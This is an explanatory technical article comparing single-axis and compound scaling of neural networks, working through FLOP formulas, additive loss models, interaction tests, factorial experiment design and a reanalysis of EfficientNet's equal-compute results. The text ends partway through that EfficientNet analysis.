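# Scaling neural networks one dimension at a time or several together: compound scaling and what the evidence shows

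## What can be scaled, and the two questions about scaling it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. Developers usually settle on a design at a modest size and enlarge it as computing power allows, since larger networks trained on more examples tend to make fewer mistakes. They can put more units in each layer, add more layers, use more detailed inputs, collect more training examples, or move to a bigger version of the task. Each of these is an axis of scaling. Single-axis scaling puts all the extra computing power into one axis and holds the others fixed, while compound scaling divides it among several axes in fixed proportions.

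### The axes in one small network

Much of the early evidence comes from convolutional networks, which are mostly used on images. Such a network treats an image as a square grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers called channels. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), and the later layers of a network have dozens or hundreds. A convolutional layer computes a new list for each cell from the cells around it, usually a 3-by-3 patch, and applies the same weights everywhere on the grid.

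ResNet-18, the example used here, is the smallest of five networks for classifying photographs in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It shrinks an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 56 by 56 cells, then passes the result through four stages of four convolutional layers each. One layer before the stages and one after them bring the total to eighteen. Every layer in the first stage has 64 channels.

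Width is the number of channels in each layer, so doubling the width of ResNet-18 gives its first stage 128 channels and doubles the number in each later stage. Depth is the number of layers. Resolution is the side length of the input image in pixels. The network shrinks each side of the image by a factor of four before the first stage, so a 448-pixel image gives that stage a grid of 112 by 112. Data is the number of training examples, here 1.28 million.

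Problem size, meaning how large an instance of the task is, has no obvious counterpart in an image classifier but is clearer in board games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses Hex, in which two players race to connect their own sides of a rhombic board, partly because the board is so easy to enlarge. A network that plays on a 9-by-9 board faces a different and harder game than one that plays on a 5-by-5 board. Image resolution is less clearly a measure of problem size, because the classifier's task stays the same even though a blurrier picture makes it harder.

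### What each axis costs

The cost of a convolutional layer follows from counting multiplications, as Dollár, Singh and Girshick (2021), in *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling*, set out. Take a layer that reads $w$ channels and writes $w$ channels on a grid $r$ cells on a side, using patches of $k$ by $k$ cells. To produce one output number, the layer multiplies each of the $k^2w$ numbers in a patch by a weight and adds up the products. It produces $w$ such numbers for each cell, and the grid has $r^2$ cells. One layer therefore costs $k^2w^2r^2$ operations, and a stage of $d$ identical layers costs

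$$\text{FLOPs} = k^2 \, d \, w^2 r^2 .$$

FLOPs here means the number of arithmetic operations in one pass over one image. Dollár and colleagues and He and colleagues count a multiply and the add that follows it as one operation; papers that count them separately get figures twice as large. The patch size $k$ normally stays fixed when a network grows, so FLOPs are proportional to $dw^2r^2$. Doubling the depth $d$ doubles the FLOPs. Doubling the width $w$ quadruples them, because each layer then has twice as many input channels and twice as many output channels. Doubling the resolution $r$ also quadruples them, because the grid doubles in both directions.

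For the first stage of ResNet-18 the formula gives $9 \times 4 \times 64^2 \times 56^2$, about 0.46 billion FLOPs. There are many ways to spend four times that:

| Change to the first stage | Layers | Channels | Grid side | FLOPs (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 64 | 56 | 0.46 |
| Depth × 4 | 16 | 64 | 56 | 1.85 |
| Width × 2 | 4 | 128 | 56 | 1.85 |
| Resolution × 2 | 4 | 64 | 112 | 1.85 |
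| Depth × 2, width × 1.41 | 8 | 90 | 56 | 1.83 |

Real networks follow the rule closely, though not perfectly. In an example from *Exploring the Design Space of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks at Large Scale* (2016), going from 227-pixel to 454-pixel images multiplies an older network's computation by 4.3 rather than 4, because of padding at the edges of the grids. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) halved the width of the standard model in *MobileNets*, a family of small networks for phones, which reduced its computation from 569 to 149 million operations, slightly more than a quarter. The reduction fell short of the rule because MobileNets split each convolution into two steps, and one step filters every channel separately, so its computation grows only in proportion to width.

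The formula does not include the amount of training data. Adding training images doesn't change the computation needed to classify one image, but it increases the computation needed for training in direct proportion if the network still makes the same number of passes over the data.

### ImageNet accuracy and power laws

Nearly all the vision results use the 1,000-category ImageNet classification task from the *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists about 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images for which the network's best guess matches the label, and top-1 error is the percentage for which it doesn't. Most papers since 2017 report top-1 results on the validation images.

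Small differences in this number may not be meaningful. With 50,000 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.2 points at 76 percent accuracy. The labels are also imperfect. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and found that about 12 percent of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed objects from more than one category.

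Later work, especially on language models, tends to report loss, the quantity that training pushes down, and to summarise it with a power law. In the simplest version, loss depends on compute $C$ as

$$L = E + A\,C^{-\beta}.$$

$E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large $C$ gets. The loss above $E$ shrinks by the same fraction each time $C$ doubles, and the scaling exponent $\beta$ sets that fraction. If $\beta$ is 0.1, each doubling removes about 7 percent of the loss above $E$, so halving it takes ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the compute. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies and found that researchers most often used parameter count and data as the inputs to scaling laws. The usual formula adds one power-law term for each, which assumes that the axes do not affect one another. Sengupta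 and colleagues also warn that these laws do not always carry over to other architectures and training methods.

### One axis at a time, up to 2018

Researchers scaled depth first, but by 2015 simply stacking more layers had stopped working. He and colleagues found that an ordinary 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54 percent, compared with 27.94 percent for an 18-layer one. The deeper network also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the explanation. They solved the problem with shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output so that the block has to learn only a correction. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 percent, and networks of 50, 101 and 152 layers reached 22.85, 21.75 and 21.43 percent. The gains shrank quickly as depth increased. Going from 50 to 101 layers doubled the computation from 3.8 to 7.6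 billion FLOPs and lowered the error by 1.1 points, while going to 152 layers added another 3.7 billion FLOPs and lowered it by 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny images, a 1,202-layer network did worse than a 110-layer one, and He and colleagues suspected overfitting in that case.

In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) thought that most of the layers in very deep, thin networks were wasted. Widening the 18-layer ImageNet network by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3 reduced its error from 30.4 percent to 27.06, 25.58 and 24.06 percent. (These figures are not directly comparable with those of He and colleagues, who averaged over ten crops of each image, because Zagoruyko and Komodakis used one.) Tripling the width takes close to nine times the FLOPs, since FLOPs grow roughly with the square of width. On CIFAR-10, a 16-layer network at eight times the usual width had an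 error of 4.27 percent, compared with 4.92 percent for a thin 1,001-layer network with a similar number of parameters.

Howard and colleagues reduced the width of a network to make it small enough to fit on a phone. Their model scored 70.6 percent top-1 accuracy at full width, 68.4 at three quarters, 63.7 at half, and 50.6 at a quarter. When they removed layers instead, the model scored 65.3 percent at 307 million operations, about three points below the three-quarter-width version at 325 million, so for this design it mattered whether they cut width or depth.

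Resolution rose more gradually. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) traces it from 224 pixels in early networks to 299, then 331, then 480 by 2018. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the extra detail, because higher resolution also requires more computation. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) tested this by training three networks on inputs of 299, 151 and 79 pixels, with the early layers changed so that all three needed nearly the same amount of computation. Their accuracies were 76.6, 76.4 and 75.2 percent. The network with the smallest input received about a fourteenth as many pixels as the one with the largest, and its accuracy was 1.4 points lower. In that network, at least, computation seems to have mattered much more than detail.

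### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Tan and Le observed in 2019 that researchers had usually scaled only one of the three dimensions. Whether that was a mistake depends on which question we ask about scaling.

(a) Does joint scaling give lower error than single-axis scaling for the same amount of compute? Researchers can test this by training the four enlarged networks in the table above, or others like them, and comparing their error rates.

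(b) Do measurements along separate axes predict the joint result? To test this, an experimenter measures the gains from extra depth alone and extra width alone, adds them, and compares the sum with the gain from a network that has both. The difference between the two is the interaction.

A made-up example pulls the two apart. Suppose a network's error, in percent, is

$$10 + 8 \cdot 2^{-a} + 8 \cdot 2^{-b},$$

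where $a$ is the number of times the developer has doubled compute by adding depth, and $b$ the number of times by adding width. The error starts at 26. Two doublings spent on depth bring it to 20, and so do two spent on width. One doubling on each brings it to 18, so joint scaling wins by two points at the same cost. Yet there is no interaction at all. Depth alone saves 4 points, width alone saves 4, and the two together save exactly 8. The joint network wins only because the first doubling on either axis is worth more than the second.

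Other combinations of answers are possible. If the joint network had come out at 19 instead of 18, the answer to (a) would still be yes, but the sum of the separate gains would be off by a point. If width had no effect, so that its term stayed at 8, the separate measurements would predict the joint result perfectly, but joint scaling would lose, with an error of 22 against 20. A win for compound scaling is therefore not evidence that the axes help each other. Whether the axes interact also depends on how error is measured, since gains that add up in percentage points generally don't add up in the logarithm of the error.

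A looser version of (b) is also possible. A developer may want only the right proportions, such as how much depth to add for a given increase in width, and not the large network's exact error. Separate measurements could give roughly the right proportions even if they predicted the wrong error.

### Why it would help to measure the axes separately

Question (b) matters in practice mostly because training runs cost money. If a researcher wants to try four values on each of five axes, a star sweep, which varies one axis at a time around a central network, takes 16 training runs. A grid sweep, which tries every combination, takes 1,024. Howard and colleagues could train the full grid for their two axes, width and resolution, because it came to 16 small networks. Dollár and colleagues point out that when models are large enough, it may be feasible to train only a handful, or just one.

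Experiments already take up a large part of the budget at AI companies. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of released models account for about 10 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest includes scaling experiments, but also work such as generating synthetic data and training unreleased models, so the estimate does not isolate the cost of the experiments. According to *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), fitting and checking a scaling law at industrial scale can cost around a million dollars before the real training starts.

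Small runs take far less compute, but their results can be misleading. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with as few as 4 million parameters, which takes under an hour on one graphics processor. They could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings, such as learning rate, at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A one-axis sweep that keeps the settings fixed may therefore measure the effect of bad tuning as much as the effect of the axis.

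When small runs predict large ones, it matters which small runs were used. In *Predict before you train* (2026), a power law fitted to small particle-physics models predicted the loss of five larger ones to within one percent, at up to 113 times the compute of the biggest run in the fit. The fit used 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, so the small runs had already varied both quantities together. The result is therefore evidence that small runs can predict large ones, but not that varying each quantity separately can predict the effect of varying both. A full grid may not be necessary. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) reports that carefully chosen runs recovered the result of a dense grid with a tenth to a hundredth of the compute, and that two equally small sets of runs can give fits of very different accuracy. A star sweep is one such small set, and it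 leaves out every network in which two axes have changed at once.

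## What diminishing returns alone predict

To predict the loss of a network with two enlarged axes from sweeps that enlarged only one, a researcher has to assume how the axes combine. The simplest assumption is the additive model, in which loss is a constant plus one term for each axis. Under this model, joint scaling usually beats scaling a single axis, even though the axes don't interact.

### The additive model and its floors

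Let $x$ be the factor by which a developer multiplies compute through one axis, and $y$ the factor for the other. If $x$ stands for depth and $y$ for width, $x = 4$ means four times as many layers, but $y = 4$ means only twice as many channels, because FLOPs grow with the square of width. The baseline network has $x = y = 1$, and total compute is $xy$ times the baseline's. The additive model is

$$L(x,y) = A\,x^{-\alpha} + B\,y^{-\beta} + E .$$

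$A$ and $B$ are the amounts of loss that scaling along each axis could still remove, and the exponents and $E$ mean the same as in the one-term power law. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) arrived at this form for model size and data in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, after seeing that gains from scaling either one level off at a point set by the other.

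Take $A$, $B$ and $E$ as 1 and both exponents as 0.5:

$$L = x^{-0.5} + y^{-0.5} + 1 .$$

The loss starts at 3. Putting the full 16-fold increase in compute into $x$ lowers it to $0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25$. Splitting the increase evenly, with a factor of 4 on each axis, lowers it to $0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.0$. As in the earlier made-up example, the split gives a lower loss because returns diminish on each axis.

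Scaling $x$ alone leaves the $y$ term at 1, so the loss stays above 2 however much compute is added. The even split reaches a loss of 2 at 16 times the compute, and its loss keeps falling with more compute.

| Compute | All on one axis | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.41 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 256 | 2.06 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 2.01 | 1.20 |

At twice the compute, the two strategies differ by less than 0.03, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. The gap becomes obvious only when compute grows a lot. At 16-fold growth, though, the even split already has a large advantage in compute, because it needs only about 6.6 times the baseline's compute, rather than 16 times, to reach 2.25.

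With an even split, the loss is $2C^{-0.25} + 1$, where $C$ is total compute. The exponent is half the exponent on either axis because each axis receives half of the doublings in compute. A researcher who measured an exponent of 0.5 on each axis and expected the same exponent from joint scaling would be far too optimistic.

### The balance condition

Suppose a developer increases $x$ by 1 percent and cuts $y$ by 1 percent, which leaves total compute almost unchanged. The change in $x$ lowers the loss by about $0.01\,\alpha A x^{-\alpha}$, and the change in $y$ raises it by about $0.01\,\beta B y^{-\beta}$. If the reduction is larger, the swap was worth making, and the developer should make another. The swaps stop paying when

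$$\alpha A\,x^{-\alpha} = \beta B\,y^{-\beta} .$$

At the best split, a further 1 percent of growth on either axis would lower the loss equally. This condition, $x\,\partial L/\partial x = y\,\partial L/\partial y$, holds for any smooth loss, additive or not, unless the best choice is to leave one axis at its starting value. A developer can check whether the current network meets it by changing each axis slightly on its own.

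Under the additive model, combining this condition with $xy = C$ shows that $x$ should grow as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $y$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. Each doubling of compute should therefore be split in the same way, which is the fixed-proportions rule of compound scaling. The axis with the smaller exponent gets the larger share, because its term shrinks more slowly and so takes more compute to reduce at the same rate as the other. If $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.5, two thirds of the doublings should go to $x$.

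### When one axis wins

Now suppose the baseline has little left to gain from $x$:

$$L = 0.2\,x^{-0.5} + y^{-0.5} + 1 .$$

The loss starts at 2.2. Putting the whole 16-fold increase in compute into $y$ gives $0.2 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.45$, and the even split gives $0.1 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.6$. Scaling a single axis gives the lower loss here, even though returns diminish on both axes as before.

The balance condition requires $y = 25x$. Until compute has grown 25-fold, $x$ should stay at 1 and all extra compute should go into $y$. After that, the two axes should grow by equal factors. At 100 times the compute, the best choice is $x = 2$ and $y = 50$, with a loss of 1.28, compared with 1.30 for $y$ alone and 1.38 for the even split. The even split doesn't catch up with $y$ alone until compute has grown 625-fold. An experimenter who compared only the even split and $y$ alone at 100 times the compute would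 wrongly conclude that joint scaling is worse, because the joint split of $x = 2$ and $y = 50$ has a lower loss than either.

The baseline has too much $x$ for its $y$. Cutting $x$ to a fifth of its value and multiplying $y$ by five would lower the loss from 2.2 to 1.89 without using more compute. So when one scaling strategy beats another, part of the difference may come from the shape of the baseline.

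### Testing for an interaction

None of these comparisons measures whether the axes affect each other. For that, an experimenter needs the interaction:

$$I = L(x,y) - L(x,1) - L(1,y) + L(1,1) .$$

In the first example, with $x = y = 4$, this is $2.0 - 2.5 - 2.5 + 3 = 0$. A negative value would mean that scaling both dimensions together reduced the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains, and a positive value would mean that the gains overlapped.

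An equal-compute comparison at 16 times the baseline trains the networks $(1,1)$, $(16,1)$, $(1,16)$ and $(4,4)$. Their losses in the example are 3, 2.25, 2.25 and 2. The interaction at $(4,4)$ also depends on the losses of $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$, which have not been trained. If both had a loss of 2.5, the interaction would be zero. At 2.4 it would be $+0.2$, and at 2.6 it would be $-0.2$. The four results are consistent with all three possibilities, so the even split's 0.25 advantage is not evidence for any of them. Training the two missing networks would take only 4 units of compute each, on top of the 49 already used. Testing for an interaction with $(16,1)$ and $(1,16)$ instead would require training $(16,16)$, which takes 256 units.

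If the interaction is zero everywhere, two one-axis sweeps are enough to predict every joint network. They also determine $E$. In the example, each sweep levels off at 2 and the baseline is at 3, so $E = 2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, although neither sweep gets below 2. But this calculation assumes additivity, which the sweeps can't test because they contain no joint networks. Any errors in the two estimated floors also add together in the estimate of $E$.

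Growing both axes together in every run creates a different problem, because it becomes hard to tell their effects apart. Many language-model developers train all their models on the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that such runs can barely separate the model-size term from the data term when the two exponents are close. The same happens in the example if a researcher trains only even splits. Coefficients of 1 and 1 fit those runs perfectly, and so do 0.2 and 1.8, but the two pairs imply very different ways to allocate more compute. In the paper's experiments with about 1,900 small language models, varying the ratio more freely gave better predictions in 97.3 percent of comparisons, even against runs at 12 different fixed ratios.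 Adding an interaction term to the formula makes the problem worse, because one more quantity must be estimated from the same runs.

### The scale of measurement

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the units. Suppose a baseline network has an error of 20 percent, enlarging either axis alone lowers it to 16, and enlarging both lowers it to 12.8. In percentage points the interaction is $12.8 - 16 - 16 + 20 = 0.8$, so the gains overlap. Without overlap, two reductions of 4 points would have lowered the error to 12. In logarithms there is no interaction, because each enlargement removes a fifth of the remaining error and $20 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 12.8$.

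Measuring loss on a log scale can also make additive gains appear to reinforce each other. If enlarging either axis alone lowers the loss from 3 to 2.5, and enlarging both lowers it to 2, the gains are additive because each enlargement removes 0.5. But the first removes 17 percent of the loss and the second removes 20 percent of what remains, which is a larger drop on a log scale.

Psychologists ran into this problem when they used the proportion of correct answers to study memory. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that researchers who know only that their measure rises with the quantity they care about can safely interpret an interaction only if it is a crossover, in which one factor changes the ranking of the other factor's conditions. When both factors have an effect, a finding of no interaction is no safer to interpret. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011),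 in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100-kilometre drive, where speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves about 14. Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether genes and environment interact. According to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, any non-linear rescaling of an additive trait creates interactions that a large enough sample will detect.

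Crossovers occur in neural networks. In He and colleagues' experiments, extra layers raised the error of plain networks but lowered the error of networks with shortcut connections, and no change of scale can remove that reversal. Crossovers between dimensions such as width and depth should be less common as long as increasing either one still helps. In that case, a change of scale can remove most interactions between them.

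The answer to question (a), whether joint scaling beats single-axis scaling at equal compute, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure error. The network with the lowest error also has the lowest log error, so the winner and the best split stay the same. The answer to question (b), whether separate measurements predict the joint result, does depend on the scale. A developer who knows in advance that gains add up in log error can multiply the two ratios and predict 12.8 exactly. If the developer chooses the scale after seeing all four results, the fact that the gains add up is not evidence of anything, because without a crossover some scale will always make them add up. For real networks the evidence is mixed. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that a formula fits language-model loss better when it raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power, whereas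 *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) found that a plain sum best described errors in vision-language models.

Whether joint scaling beats scaling one axis also depends on how the gains combine. Suppose that every enlargement of either axis removes a fifth of the remaining error. Two enlargements then reduce the error from 20% to 12.8%, whether they are on the same axis or one on each. Returns still diminish, from 4 percentage points to 3.2, but the split makes no difference. If one axis removed a larger fraction than the other for the same compute, it should get all the compute. Diminishing returns are therefore not quite enough to make joint scaling win. In the additive model, it wins because enlarging $x$ reduces the further gains available from $x$ but not those from $y$.

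### One factor at a time, or several together

Statisticians were debating whether to vary factors separately or together long before neural network scaling. Field researchers at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, commonly followed the advice to ask nature one question at a time. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called this view "wholly mistaken" and recommended factorial experiments, which try the treatments in all combinations. In these terms, a star sweep is a one-factor-at-a-time design and a grid sweep is a factorial experiment.

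Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, describes a pea experiment in which six plots without nitrogen or potash yielded 317.3 pounds in total, six with nitrogen alone 365.1, six with potash alone 307.5, and six with both 327.1. The separate effects, a gain of 47.8 and a loss of 9.8, predict 355.3 for the combination, 28.2 pounds too high. This interaction was not statistically significant. If it was real, though, an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots that already had potash would have measured a gain of 19.6 pounds and dismissed nitrogen as trivial. Yates also called additivity a convention "provisionally imposed by the statistician", not something found in the data.

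Factorial designs have a second advantage, which is precision. In a two-by-two experiment, half of the plots have nitrogen and half have potash, so every plot counts towards both comparisons. Changing one factor at a time takes six plots to estimate the two effects as precisely as a factorial design does with four. When the full set of combinations is too large, an experimenter can run a balanced selection, such as an orthogonal array, in which each setting of each factor appears equally often. For seven factors with two settings each, the options compare as follows:

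| Design | Runs | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 8 | The effect of each factor with the others at baseline |
| Orthogonal array | 8 | The average effect of each factor, with a quarter of the variance, if interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 128 | All average effects and all interactions |

The argument from precision doesn't carry over well to scaling experiments. Plots of peas all cost about the same, but a network with two enlarged axes takes far more compute than a network with one. If each enlargement quadruples compute, a two-by-two factorial takes $1 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 25$ units. The three one-at-a-time networks take 9, and training each of them twice, which matches the factorial's precision, takes 18. With three axes, the factorial needs 125 units, and one-at-a-time runs of equal precision need 52. For steps this large, the reason to train joint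 networks is to find interactions.

One-at-a-time designs also have defenders. In *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) were more interested in finding better settings than in estimating effects. They studied an adaptive plan that changes one factor at a time and keeps each change that helps. Using data from 27 published full factorial experiments with 66 measured outcomes, they simulated this plan and orthogonal arrays with the same number of runs. The adaptive plan tended to find larger improvements when random error was less than a quarter of the size of the factor effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of all effects. Strong interactions favour the adaptive plan because it tests each change on top of the improvements it has already kept, whereas the array averages over many settings that nobody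 intends to use. A star sweep doesn't have this advantage, because it returns to the same central network after each change.

Frey and colleagues also cite an earlier rule of thumb from the statistician Cuthbert Daniel, which limits one-at-a-time experiments to effects at least four times as large as the random error. Training runs often meet that standard. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Biswa Sengupta (2026) tested five design changes to a language model with about 51 million parameters. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.0036 nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, and the largest average gain was 0.098 nats. One-at-a-time testing was still misleading for one change, a gate on the output of the attention layers. Adding the gate alone to the baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats, about five times the noise, but its average effect across combinations with the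 other changes was an increase of 0.0018 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Sengupta ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each of them twice. The large gains mostly added up, and the biggest interaction between two changes altered the benefit of one of them by about 0.024 nats. Because only half the combinations were run, each two-way interaction is mixed up with a three-way interaction among the other three changes, which statisticians call aliasing. Repeating the same runs reduces the noise but can't separate the two. Sengupta also couldn't tell whether removing the gate would improve the model with all five changes, which had the lowest loss of the 16, because the version with only the other four wasn't run.

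## EfficientNet's equal-compute comparison

The best-known evidence that joint scaling beats single-axis scaling comes from EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Tan and Le built at Google. They tested question (a) directly by enlarging one small network in four ways, each with about the same amount of compute, and comparing the results. Their paper also introduced a better small network and trained it with a modern recipe, and its most quoted results combine the effects of joint scaling, the new network and the recipe.

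### One setting for three dimensions

Tan and Le treat scaling as a constrained optimisation problem. The design of the baseline network stays fixed, including its type of layer and the way its layers and channels are divided among stages. The developer chooses only three multipliers, $d$ for depth, $w$ for width and $r$ for resolution, and applies each one uniformly to the whole network:

$$\max_{d,w,r}\ \text{accuracy}(d,w,r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FLOPs} \le F, \quad \text{memory} \le M .$$

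$F$ and $M$ are the limits on computation and memory. Solving this directly for a large network would mean training many large networks, so they tied the three multipliers to a single number $\phi$, the compound coefficient:

$$d = \alpha^{\phi}, \quad w = \beta^{\phi}, \quad r = \gamma^{\phi}, \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha\,\beta^2\gamma^2 \approx 2 .$$

$\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ must each be at least 1. Since FLOPs are proportional to $dw^2r^2$, raising $\phi$ by one roughly doubles them, and the three constants determine how much of each doubling comes from depth, width and resolution.

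The first step was to set $\phi$ to 1 and try a small grid of constants on EfficientNet-B0, a network with 0.39 billion FLOPs that takes 224-pixel images. The best values were 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution, which together multiply FLOPs by 1.92. On a logarithmic scale, resolution accounts for about 43 percent of the increase, and depth and width for a little under 30 percent each.

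The second step was to keep those constants and raise $\phi$, which produced seven larger networks, B1 to B7. At $\phi = 7$, the formula gives 3.6 times the layers, 1.9 times the channels and 96 times the FLOPs of B0, with 596-pixel images. The actual B7 takes 600-pixel images and uses 95 times the FLOPs of B0.

The additive model from the previous section would justify this rule if B0 already met the balance condition, since each doubling of compute should then be split the same way. Tan and Le based the rule on experiments with the separate axes and did not derive it from such a model.

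### Why the width curves rise higher

Tan and Le first scaled the baseline's width, depth and resolution separately and found that accuracy levelled off at around 80 percent. They then repeated the width scaling from four starting points: the baseline, the baseline with 1.3 times the resolution, with twice the depth, and with both changes. Accuracy levelled off soonest for the unmodified baseline, and widening the deeper, higher-resolution network gave much better accuracy for the same FLOPs.

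EfficientNet's explanation is that depth, width and image resolution depend on one another. Each layer with 3-by-3 patches reaches only one cell further in each direction than the layer before it, so the same stack of layers covers a smaller part of an object when the image is larger. Extra layers restore the coverage, and extra channels let the network represent the finer patterns in a larger image.

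This may well be right, but the additive model also predicts higher curves, because reducing the depth and resolution terms improves every point on a width curve by the same amount. The curve also moves to the right, because doubling the depth and multiplying resolution by 1.3 takes about 3.4 times the FLOPs at every width. The figure's FLOPs axis is linear, which stretches the shifted curve and makes it appear to keep rising for longer. To find an interaction, one would have to compare the accuracy gained from the same increase in width, say from 1 to 2, at each combination of depth and resolution.

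### Four ways to spend four times the compute

In the main comparison, Tan and Le enlarged B0 to between 1.8 and 1.9 billion FLOPs in four ways. Three versions scale a single dimension, with four times the depth, twice the width or twice the resolution. The compound version multiplies depth by 1.4, width by 1.2 and resolution by 1.3, which are the scaling constants squared ($\phi = 2$) and rounded. Tan and Le made similar comparisons for ResNet-50 and two generations of MobileNet. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

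| Network | Baseline | Depth alone | Width alone | Resolution alone | Compound | Lead over best single axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 81.1 | 2.0 |
| MobileNetV1 | 70.6 | not listed | 74.2 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 1.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 0.7 |

Compound scaling wins in every row. Over a wider range of sizes, Tan and Le report a lead of up to 2.5 points for B0. (Versions of the paper disagree about B0's own accuracy in this comparison. One lists 77.3 percent and another 76.3, with identical figures for the four enlarged networks. The difference has no effect on the leads, but it matters a great deal for question (b).)

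The comparison gives one result per network, with no repeated runs from different random starting weights. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), a study of how to choose network shapes, retrained B0 to B5 with a simpler recipe and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.16 points across repeated runs. If Tan and Le's runs varied by as much as 0.16, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.23. B0's two-point lead is far larger than that, and the 0.6-point lead on MobileNetV2 is more than two and a half times as large. Only 0.2 points separate depth, width and resolution on B0, so their ranking could be due to chance.

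The networks also differed slightly in compute. The compound-scaled MobileNetV2 used 1.3 billion FLOPs and the depth-scaled one 1.2 billion. Quadrupling compute by adding depth raised accuracy by 4.8 points, or 2.4 per doubling, so 8 percent more compute might account for up to 0.3 points, about half of compound scaling's lead. For ResNet-50, compute differed from the depth-scaled network's by only 3 percent, or about 0.05 points by a similar estimate. The MobileNetV1 comparison has no depth-scaled version, so compound scaling's lead there is only over the better of width and resolution scaling.

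However, the MobileNetV1 comparison may understate what joint scaling can do. It used the same multipliers as B0 (1.4, 1.2 and 1.3), and a grid search around MobileNetV1 itself might have found better ones. Some evidence suggests that the best proportions differ between networks. Doubling B0's resolution helped it as much as quadrupling its depth, whereas the resolution-scaled MobileNetV2 scored two points lower than the depth-scaled one. A rule that gives resolution the largest share of compute should therefore suit B0 better, and joint scaling does have the larger lead on B0.

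The answer to question (a) is yes for these four networks at roughly four times their original compute. The advantage varies by a factor of three, and for MobileNetV2 it is small enough to be worth checking with more closely matched compute and a few repeated runs.

### Checking whether the separate gains add up

Tan and Le did not test whether the gains from scaling each dimension alone predict the gain from scaling them together, but their results allow a rough check. The calculations here are not theirs.

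From a baseline of 77.3 percent, scaling depth alone gained 1.7 points, width alone 1.6 and resolution alone 1.8, for a total of 5.1. The compound network gained 3.8. Each single-axis network took a much larger step along its axis than the compound network did, so the shortfall is not evidence that the gains overlap. If the gains added, 5.1 points would be the gain for a network with four times the depth, twice the width and twice the resolution, which would need 64 times B0's compute.

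Predicting the compound network's accuracy requires an assumption about how accuracy grew as each dimension was scaled. If it rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, multiplying depth by 1.4 should bring 24 percent of the gain from multiplying it by 4, because log 1.4 is 24 percent of log 4.

| Axis | Gain at four times the compute | Compute multiplier in the compound network | Share of the log distance | Expected gain |
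|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1.7 | 1.40 | 24% | 0.41 |
| Width | 1.6 | 1.44 | 26% | 0.42 |
| Resolution | 1.8 | 1.69 | 38% | 0.68 |
| Together | 5.1 | 3.41 | | 1.51 |

On this assumption the compound network should have gained only about 1.5 points. At the opposite extreme, if each axis delivered its whole gain within the first small step, the compound network should have gained all 5.1. It actually gained 3.8. Either each axis saturates early or the axes reinforce each other, and we can't tell which from the comparison of enlarged networks.

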